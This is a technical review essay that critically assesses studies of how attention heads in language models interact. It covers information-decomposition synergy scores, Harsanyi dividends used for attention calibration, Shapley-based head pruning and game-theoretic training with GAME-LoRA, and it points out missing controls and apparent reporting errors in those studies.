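Co-information combines redundancy and synergy into one number, so they can cancel. Partial information decomposition keeps them separate. Riedl and Rosas (2026) explain in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that it splits what two sources reveal about a target into four parts: redundant information available from either source, unique information from each, and synergistic information available only from both together. The three measurable mutual informations give three equations for these four unknowns, so researchers need another rule. A common choice,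 the minimum rule, sets redundancy to the smaller of the two sources' mutual informations with the target. Riedl and Rosas describe this as an upper bound on redundancy, and Pérez-Reche notes that the many alternative rules disagree on actual systems.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, apply a version for changes over time, called integrated information decomposition, to pairs of attention heads. For their main model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the procedure is:

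1. Let the model answer 10 questions from GSM8K. At each generated token, record the length (L2 norm) of every head's output vector.
2. For each pair of heads, treat the two lengths at one token as the sources and the two lengths at the next token as the target.
3. Split the information that the sources carry about the target into 16 terms, one for each combination of a type of information now and a type at the next token.
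4. Keep two of the terms. The composition score is information that is synergistic at both tokens, and the preservation score is information that is redundant at both.
5. Average each score over all the pairs that include a given head, and subtract preservation from composition.

Heads with high composition scores were concentrated in the middle layers, and heads with high preservation scores were more common in the outer ones. The pattern varied between models. The composition region began earlier in Qwen3-4B and was broader in Qwen3-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two kinds of head alternated across the intermediate layers, and in Gemma 3 12B the pattern was broad and noisy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the outer layers mainly preserve and route information, while the middle layers combine it into more abstract representations.

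Their method follows *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026), which used prompts from six kinds of task and found synergistic middle layers in models from several families. In Pythia-1B, a model with published training checkpoints, the pattern was absent at the start of training and appeared gradually, so it is not a fixed property of the architecture.

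Both teams also intervened on the heads. Zhang and colleagues removed heads cumulatively, except those in the first and last layers, and measured accuracy on GSM8K. Accuracy fell most when they removed composition heads first, less when they chose heads at random, and least when they removed preservation heads first. They report the same order for all five models they tested. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues added noise to a quarter of the heads and measured accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy fell most when they added noise to the most synergistic heads and least when they added it to the most redundant ones.

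These experiments show that the scores help predict which heads matter, but they don't test whether the heads combine information. A set of heads that are each important on their own would produce the same curves. Measuring the removal interactions between heads would distinguish the two cases. Depth could also explain the curves, because the composition heads are mostly in the middle layers. Random heads from the same layers would be a fairer comparison than random heads from the whole model.

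### Unrelated heads with high composition scores

The minimum rule creates a problem for the composition score. Suppose two heads are unrelated, and the current activity of each provides 1 bit of information about its own next value and none about the other's. Each head then has 1 bit of mutual information with the pair's next state, so the minimum rule counts 1 bit as shared, although the two bits are different. The following values come from working through the 16 terms with Zhang and colleagues' equations.

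| Pair of heads | Total information about the next token's activity | Preservation score | Composition score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, each predicting its own next value | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unrelated, each predicting its own next value | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Only the XOR of the two carries over | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The unrelated heads get a composition score of 2 bits, more than the XOR pair, the only pair with information that exists only in combination. If one unrelated head's current value gives more information about its next value than the other's does, the composition score is twice the smaller amount. The score therefore rises when heads have steady activity that differs from other heads' activity, whether or not they combine any information.

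This suggests a simpler explanation. Preservation heads may resemble many other heads in their activity, while composition heads may be more distinctive. Removing a distinctive head would plausibly do more damage because fewer other heads could replace it. One could test between the two explanations by recalculating the scores after shifting one head's record in time relative to the other's. This would keep each head's steadiness but break the relationship between the two heads. If the composition scores stayed high, they would not be measuring joint information.

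Using only the length of a head's output also discards its direction, a simplification that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge. This matters especially for opposing heads. If two heads always write equally long vectors in opposite directions, their records are identical, so the method would give them a high preservation score and no composition score, although they cancel each other's contributions to the residual stream.

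Riedl and Rosas point out that these scores cover only pairs of heads and that the results depend on the choice of parts, target, time interval and redundancy rule. They recommend repeating an analysis with different choices. Rosas also co-authored the study by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, which Riedl and Rosas present as evidence for a synergistic core.

### Where dependence and ablation disagree

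Measuring dependence has practical advantages over masking. It does not put the model into unusual states, so the results describe heads as they normally operate. It does not require a correct answer, so it is suitable for open-ended text. It also takes less computation, because one run per question provides the records for every pair and triple of heads, while a full table of dividends requires a separate run for every coalition. The results can help researchers choose which heads to mask.

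But dependence can come entirely from a shared input. Pérez-Reche reviews models in which variables that never affect one another become dependent because they all respond to the same environment. Similarly, attention heads in the same layer run in parallel, so they don't affect one another, but they all read the same residual stream. Bouchaffra measured the first layer of BERT and GPT-2, where no earlier attention has acted, so each head's attention pattern depends only on the text. Any dependence between those patterns therefore comes from the text. That dependence could be strong even if the heads' effects on the log-odds simply add, which would make every output-based dividend for two or more of them zero.

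Heads can also interact without being statistically dependent. A perfect previous-token head always attends to the position just before the current one, so it produces the same sequence for all texts of the same length. If all the questions had the same length, its entropy would be zero, and so would its mutual information with every other head. Yet in the IOI circuit, the induction heads rely on what the previous-token heads write. Pruning with Bouchaffra's score would tend to remove such heads early.

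Backup heads cause a similar difficulty because their importance changes only after another head is masked. For this reason, Gong and colleagues identified the backups in the IOI circuit much better by masking the name movers than by studying only the intact model.

The IOI circuit would also be a good test case for comparing the two approaches directly, because Aghilar and colleagues have already scored all 1,024 coalitions of ten of its heads. Recording the same heads' activity on the same prompts, without masking, would give a mutual information and a composition score for each of the 45 pairs. Researchers could then check whether either number predicts the size or sign of the pair's dividend.

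## Changing a model on the basis of head interactions

Another way to test interaction scores is to use them to change the model. If the scores measure real interactions, a change guided by them should work better than the same change made without them. An improvement alone would not validate the scores, because the change might help whichever heads it affects.

Qu and colleagues used their dividends to adjust the attention of finished models without further training. Their method, game-theoretic attention calibration (GAC), is meant to preserve heads that cooperate and reduce competition from the rest. For each layer, the procedure is:

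1. Calculate the dividends on a held-out set of labelled examples and find the coalition with the largest one. Leave the attention of its heads unchanged.
2. In all the other heads, find the tokens after the first that receive an average attention weight above 0.1.
3. Cut the attention to those tokens to a tenth.
4. Share the removed weight among the remaining tokens, in proportion to the attention they already receive.

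Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to the first token, 30% to a comma and 10% to the rest of the text. The procedure cuts the comma's share to 3%, which frees 27%. The first token is never cut but still receives part of the freed attention, so it rises to about 83%, while the rest of the text rises to only about 14%. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, calibration mainly shrinks the head's output and moves little attention to the rest of the text.

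The formula that Qu and colleagues print for the second step averages the weights a token gives out rather than the weights it receives. Taken literally, it would select the second to ninth tokens of every prompt in every head, so it is probably a mistake.

The rule uses only one of the 256 dividends in each layer. Negative dividends do not affect which heads it changes, so its success cannot show that they indicate competition. The largest dividend might belong to a single key/value group, which the rule would keep for its individual effect. Two redundant heads that do the same damage also have a positive dividend, so the rule could protect them.

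### Gains in accuracy

Steps 2 to 4 closely follow ACT, an earlier method from *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). ACT calibrates each head separately, measures accuracy on held-out examples, and keeps the change only for heads where it helps. It is therefore the closest existing baseline that ignores interactions. The table shows average accuracy on eight text-classification datasets and six multiple-choice datasets.

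| Model | Classification: unmodified | ACT | GAC | Multiple choice: unmodified | ACT | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.49 | 68.30 | 77.02 | 81.78 | 82.81 | 83.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.91 | 72.23 | 78.31 | 86.71 | 87.87 | 88.38 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 72.23 | 73.81 | 80.13 | 88.92 | 90.09 | 90.95 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.83 | 75.90 | 80.28 | 88.45 | 89.66 | 91.38 |

Two of the ACT averages here are lower than those Qu and colleagues print, which favours GAC. They print 77.23 for the 7B model on classification and 90.87 for the 14B model on multiple choice, but the scores for the individual datasets average 72.23 and 90.09.

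GAC raised the average on classification by 10.53 points for Llama and by 5.45 to 9.40 points for the Qwen models. On multiple choice, it raised the average by 1.67 to 2.93 points. GAC also beat ACT in all eight comparisons, by 4.4 to 8.7 points on classification and by 0.5 to 1.7 points on multiple choice.

Three datasets account for about 8.2 of the 10.5 points in Llama's average classification gain. Its accuracy rose from 11.60% to 43.80% on TREC, from 64.29% to 82.14% on CB (judging whether a hypothesis follows from a text) and from 73.16% to 88.34% on AGNews (sorting news articles by topic). On the other five datasets, the average gain was 3.8 points. The CB scores are all multiples of 1/56, which suggests that the test had only 56 questions, in which case Llama answered ten more correctly.

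The gains tend to be largest where the unmodified model does very badly. On SUBJ, where the model classifies sentences as subjective or objective, calibration raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 49.60% to 81.15%. A model that scores at chance on such an easy task may be predicting one label too often, and a change that reduces this bias could raise accuracy without improving how the heads work together.

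Results from Yu and colleagues make this explanation more plausible. On multiple-choice questions, ACT raised Llama2-13B-chat's average score by 2.61 points with no worked examples in the prompt, but by only 0.30 points with five. Worked examples show a model which labels to use and how to format its answer, so calibration may partly make up for their absence. The classification prompts that Qu and colleagues list contain no worked examples, although their method uses 300 labelled examples per dataset to choose heads. Adding a few of those examples to the unmodified model's prompt would give a fairer baseline.

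Qu and colleagues tested only Llama on SQuAD, where models answer questions about a passage. They report that exact match rose from 84.98 to 88.16 on the first version of the dataset, and F1 from 72.00 to 79.64. These labels must be swapped, because every exact match has a perfect F1 score, so average F1 cannot be lower than exact match. Exact match therefore probably rose by 7.64 points and F1 by 3.18. On the second version, which includes unanswerable questions, the corresponding gains were 7.67 and 4.05 points. Exact match rose more than F1 on both versions, so some of the improvement may have come from answers that were already nearly right but worded differently from the reference.

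Qu and colleagues also tested a model that processes images and text on POPE, which asks whether an object appears in a picture. Accuracy rose in all nine versions of the test, by 0.70 to 2.52 points. Labels and wording matter less in a yes-or-no test, so these smaller gains are useful evidence that calibration does more than correct the format. They did not compare GAC with ACT on POPE.

### Whether the dividends chose the right heads

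Qu and colleagues varied several parts of the method on multiple-choice questions. It outperformed the unmodified Llama model at all thresholds from 0.05 to 0.20, and when it cut the attention to between 10% and 70% of its original value. Average accuracy across these settings ranged from 82.9 to 83.5, compared with 81.8 without calibration. The mildest cut, which removed 30% of the excess attention, produced about two-thirds of the full gain. Qu and colleagues chose the final settings using the same scores that they report as their main results, but this probably made little difference because accuracy varied so little across settings.

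They also tried leaving unchanged the heads that coalitions with positive dividends have in common, rather than the heads in the coalition with the largest dividend. This worked less well. When they calibrated all the heads, accuracy fell below that of the unmodified model, so some heads need to keep their original attention.

But no experiment leaves a randomly chosen coalition unchanged. This control matters because calibrating most heads seems to do little harm. When Yu and colleagues calibrated heads of Llama2-7B-chat one at a time, accuracy on MMLU rose in more than 76.8% of cases, and the largest drop they mention was 0.39%. They left out the first two layers and the last one, where attention patterns are different. The damage from calibrating every head might therefore come mainly from a few sensitive layers, and leaving almost any coalition there unchanged might prevent it.

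Three controls would show how much the dividends contribute:

| Heads left unchanged in each layer | Conclusion if accuracy is as high as with GAC |
|---|---|
| A random coalition of the same size | The choice of heads within the layer does not matter |
| The same number of groups, chosen for their individual effects | Individual effects are enough |
| The coalition with the highest score v(S) | The scores are enough, without the dividends |

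The third control may be the hardest to beat. The score v(S) measures how well the model does with the attention of every group outside S flattened, which resembles what calibration does to those groups. The dividend subtracts the contributions of smaller coalitions, and there is no obvious reason to do that when looking for the best set of heads to keep. Qu and colleagues already have the scores needed to choose the heads for the second and third controls, so only the final accuracy tests would require new runs.

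The comparison with ACT does not replace these controls, because the methods differ in more than their use of interactions. ACT selects individual heads, while GAC selects key/value groups. ACT's threshold for excess attention is five times the average, or 5/N in a prompt of N tokens, while GAC's is 0.1. The two thresholds are equal only when the prompt has 50 tokens. With 200 tokens, ACT's threshold is 0.025, so ACT calibrates more tokens.

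Even a successful comparison with random heads would need careful interpretation. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) repeated an experiment that made a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by changing the output of 16 of its 1,024 heads, chosen because their activity best distinguished true answers from false ones. The original edit, which adds a fixed vector to each head's output, worked much better on these heads than on random sets of 16. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set, the random heads often worked just as well. They also tried editing 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and for five of them the edit was as effective as training the whole model.

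The chosen heads had therefore looked special partly because the original edit was far from optimal. GAC also uses a simple, fixed edit. If it beat random coalitions, this would show that the dividends identify good places for that edit, but not that those heads cooperate. However, GAC doesn't train its edit, so it has much less freedom to produce a desired behaviour by editing arbitrary heads.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), a study of where models store facts, notes that a successful edit also doesn't show whether edits work better at locations with stronger evidence. One could test this for GAC by keeping the coalition with the largest dividend, then the one with the tenth largest, then the hundredth, and so on. If the dividends are informative, accuracy should fall roughly in that order, at least among coalitions of the same size.

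### The rise in the total dividend

Qu and colleagues also offer more direct evidence that calibration increases cooperation. The sum of the dividends was negative in all 32 layers of the Llama model before calibration and positive in all of them after, ranging from 42.93 in layer 2 to 425.78 in layer 3. In layer 0, it rose from −3.93 to 371.50. Qu and colleagues conclude that most coalitions have become synergistic.

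By the efficiency axiom, the dividends of all non-empty coalitions add up to v(N) − v(∅), the layer's joint gain. A larger total therefore means only that masking the whole layer does more damage, not that the groups interact more. For example, if each of the eight groups adds 0.5 to the log-odds regardless of the others, the total is 4, but every dividend for two or more groups is zero.

The numbers are also implausibly large. Log-odds of 371.5 correspond to an error probability of about 10^−161. The total is v(N) − v(∅), so v(N) itself could be smaller, but only if v(∅) were very negative. Calibration raised accuracy by a few points on multiple-choice questions and by about ten on classification, so it could hardly have changed the average log-odds by hundreds.

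Leaving the single groups out of the sum would not solve the problem. The sum would then equal the joint gain minus the eight groups' separate gains. With a joint gain near zero, those separate gains would have to average about −46 in log-odds for the sum to reach 371.50.

The heat maps don't resolve this either. Their colour scale runs from −1 to 1 and each layer has 256 coalitions, so a layer's total could not exceed 256 if every value fit on the scale. The printed total exceeds 256 in 17 of the 32 layers, so either the colours cut off larger values or the totals use different units. The paper also doesn't explain how it scaled these "relative" values. If the scaling differed before and after calibration, the two totals cannot be compared.

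One possible explanation is that the later totals add the 256 scores, not the dividends. A sum of 371.50 would then mean average log-odds of 1.45, or a probability of about 81%, which is reasonable. But if the earlier totals were also sums of scores, the average log-odds would be within 0.02 of zero in every layer, which would be a strange coincidence. This is only a guess, but the source code could settle it.

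Even with consistent units, changes in the dividends would be hard to interpret, because calibration changes how far each head is from its masked state. If calibration made a head's attention completely uniform, masking the head would have no effect, and all its dividends would be zero. Negative dividends could then disappear without the heads cooperating any better. For a head that attends mostly to the first token, calibration can instead move attention further from uniform, so masking the head may have a larger effect than before. A better test would compare the dividends of coalitions of two or more groups, on the same scale and with the same prompts, and report v(N) and v(∅) separately.

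### Removing heads that do harm

Pruning removes heads permanently. It is a simpler test because, once the heads are chosen, there is no further choice about how to adjust them. *Shapley Head Pruning*, a 2022 paper by William Held and Diyi Yang, used pruning to study interference in XLM-R, a multilingual model with 144 heads. Adding languages to a model of fixed size eventually makes it worse at each of them. Held and Yang suspected that some heads specialised in certain languages and added noise when the model processed others.

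Held and Yang trained the model for each task on English examples only, then estimated every head's Shapley value separately for each language. The value function was accuracy on 512 examples. An exact calculation would require evaluating 2^144 coalitions, so they sampled random orders in which to remove the heads and stopped each sequence of removals once half the heads were gone. The estimates therefore describe what a head does when most of the model is intact. They then removed only the heads whose Shapley values were negative with high statistical confidence, without retraining the model.

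On XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, removing four to nine heads raised accuracy in all 15 languages. Gains ranged from 0.37 points in Swahili to 3.78 in Chinese and averaged 1.59. Removing the same number of random heads usually lowered accuracy, for example from 84.1% to 81.5% in English. This control shows that the choice of heads mattered, and a similar control is missing for GAC.

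The results for identifying parts of speech were more mixed. Accuracy improved in six of 13 languages, and the other seven had no heads with clearly negative values to remove. The largest gain was in Chinese, where removing 18 heads raised accuracy from 50.2% to 62.6%. But removing 18 random heads also raised it, to 55.3%, so about two-fifths of the gain did not depend on which heads were removed.

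A Shapley value can show harm that masking one head at a time would miss. Suppose two heads each lower the score by 1 when present alone, and still lower it by only 1 when both are present. Masking either head in the intact model changes nothing, so both look harmless. Their Shapley values are −1/2 each, and removing both raises the score by 1.

Held and Yang did not test whether such interactions explain their results. Their main baseline was the gradient-based score of Michel and colleagues, which measures how strongly a head affects the loss but not whether the effect is good or bad. The Shapley values may have done better simply because they have a sign. The fifth head in the sixth layer was one of the two most harmful heads in every language except Swahili, so part of the gain probably came from its individual effect. Ranking heads by the signed change in accuracy when each one is masked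 alone would be a better baseline. It would also take much less computation than the Shapley estimates, which needed about 100 times as much as the gradient scores.

Later pruning studies have included closer comparisons. Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with a linear model that ignores interactions, but the two also differed in other ways. Bouchaffra compared entropy-based pruning only with random pruning.

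Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, use a method in which the interactions can be switched off without changing anything else. They choose heads to remove from a layer so that its output stays as close as possible to the original. If two heads write the vectors a and b, removing both causes a squared error of

|a + b|² = |a|² + |b|² + 2 a·b

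The first two terms are the errors from removing each head alone, and the last is their interaction. The algorithm removes one head at a time, choosing whichever adds the least error given the heads it has already removed. Setting the interactions to zero turns this into ordinary pruning by individual importance. Xu and colleagues report better trade-offs between accuracy and efficiency than with established pruning methods.

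In their formula, if two heads write the same vector of length 1, removing either causes a squared error of 1 and removing both causes an error of 4, so the interaction is +2. If they write opposite vectors, removing both causes no error, and the interaction is −2. Both signs reverse if the score is minus the squared error, so that higher is better. With the two heads as the only players, the Harsanyi dividend is then −2 for the duplicate heads and +2 for the opposing heads. Interpreting a positive dividend as cooperation would therefore be wrong for the opposing pair.

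These interactions also come entirely from squaring the error, since the heads' outputs add. They can be useful for pruning even if the heads do not interact in their effect on the answer. Because the error is quadratic, there are no interactions among three or more heads, so a table of pairwise interactions is enough.

### Heads as strategic players during training

In *Multi-Head Attention Is a Multi-Player Game*, published in February 2026, Kushal Chakrabarti and Nirmal Balachundar apply game theory to training rather than to dividing up a finished model's score. They treat each head as a player that chooses its own parameters. They argue that ordinary training doesn't account for two harmful effects that heads have on one another: redundancy, and correlated error, in which several heads make the same mistake and so cannot correct it.

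"Competition" in this theory refers to these costs, not to a negative dividend. Each head minimises a share of the same prediction loss, plus a penalty on the size of its own parameters, so the heads do not have conflicting goals. Chakrabarti and Balachundar show that a point where no head can improve to first order by changing its own parameters is a Nash equilibrium of this game. These are the points where ordinary training would stop, so calling them equilibria does not by itself show that the heads behave strategically.

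Their measure of these costs for each pair of heads forms an interaction matrix G:

G(i,j) = (similarity of the output matrices) × (similarity of the gradients sent back through them)

Both are cosine similarities, which range from −1 to 1. The overall strength of interaction, Γ, is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries for different heads. The main theorem concerns the price of anarchy, which is the cost at an equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost, where cost includes redundancy as well as prediction error. It states that

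price of anarchy ≤ (1 + β_R + β_C) / (1 − (L/α) Γ²)

Here β_R and β_C are the weights given to redundancy and to the amount of information each head retains, L limits how quickly the gradient of the loss can change, and α is the strength of the penalty on large parameters. The bound applies only if Γ² is less than α/L. It weakens as Γ grows, which gives a theoretical reason to reduce the interactions. But the link between G and the costs is partly assumed, because the proof takes the influence of one head's parameters on another's gradient to be at most L|G(i,j)|.

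G also omits much of what heads do, because it uses their output matrices and the gradient but not their attention patterns or values. Two heads can therefore have a high G even if they take information from entirely different tokens. Nor does G distinguish agreement from opposition. If one head's output matrix is the negative of another's, both similarities are −1 and their product is +1, the same as for two identical matrices.

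Chakrabarti and Balachundar turned the theory into a training method called GAME-LoRA. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on 20 million tokens using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. They added two penalties to the usual loss, both calculated at layer 19. The first, −log det(G + 0.01 I), where I is the identity matrix, grows when the rows of G become too similar. The second compares the outputs of each pair of heads, feature by feature.

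The second penalty does not fit the theory well. It pushes the correlation between different features of two heads towards 0, but the correlation between matching features towards 1. At its minimum, every feature of one head would perfectly predict the matching feature of every other head, so the heads would be completely redundant. Chakrabarti and Balachundar argue that matching features give the heads a common vocabulary. Pushing all the correlations towards 0 seems closer to the theory's aim of reducing redundancy, but when they tried this instead, their hallucination scores got 3% to 5% worse.

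They measured performance on six tests of hallucination, the tendency to produce false statements, and compared the results with those of ordinary LoRA training on the same data.

| Test | Ordinary training | GAME-LoRA | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.458 | 0.491 | +7% |
| HaluEval, question answering | 0.376 | 0.445 | +18% |
| HaluEval, summaries | 0.438 | 0.500 | +14% |
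| MemoTrap | 0.642 | 0.650 | +1% |
| TruthfulQA, first scoring method | 0.252 | 0.263 | +4% |
| TruthfulQA, second scoring method | 0.401 | 0.412 | +3% |

The average relative gain was 8.0%, compared with 4.5% for the next best method, and scores on tests of knowledge fell by only 0.1% on average. HaluEval accounts for more than four-fifths of the gain. In its tests, the model judges whether a text contains a hallucination, a yes-or-no question on which guessing should score about 0.5. GAME-LoRA raised the scores from below that level to at most 0.500, so the model may have become less biased towards one answer without getting better at recognising false statements. The other three gains are about one percentage point each, less than the sampling error of about 1.5 points for a single score on 1,024 questions.

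Separate tests of the penalties show that the matrix G contributed little to the reduction in hallucination. The first penalty, calculated directly from G, improved the hallucination scores by 1.7% on its own, compared with the full 8.0% for both penalties together. The second improved them by 5.1% on its own, but it uses G only to weight each pair of heads. With the chosen settings, a pair with no interaction gets a weight only about 5% higher than a pair with the maximum interaction of 1.

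Chakrabarti and Balachundar also report that the heads formed coalitions during training. They grouped the heads using the final matrix and found that interactions had increased by an average of 0.010 for the 24 pairs within groups and by about zero for the 67 pairs across groups. But they chose the groups for having strong interactions at the end of training, so pairs whose interactions had grown were more likely to be grouped together. The very small p-value they report does not account for this. They could avoid the problem by defining the groups from one training run and measuring the changes in another.

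Their results do not establish their claim that Γ causes hallucination. The evidence is a curve, fitted to measurements from training runs, that explains 53% of the variation in hallucination. Γ and hallucination both change as training proceeds, so they could be correlated even if neither affects the other.

Calculating Harsanyi dividends before and after GAME-LoRA could provide an independent check on whether the training reduces overlap in what the heads contribute to the answer, or changes only the similarity of their outputs and gradients. The 91 pairs in the coalition analysis imply 14 heads in the layer, although the paper gives 16. Fourteen heads form 16,384 coalitions, and evaluating all of them is feasible for such a small model.
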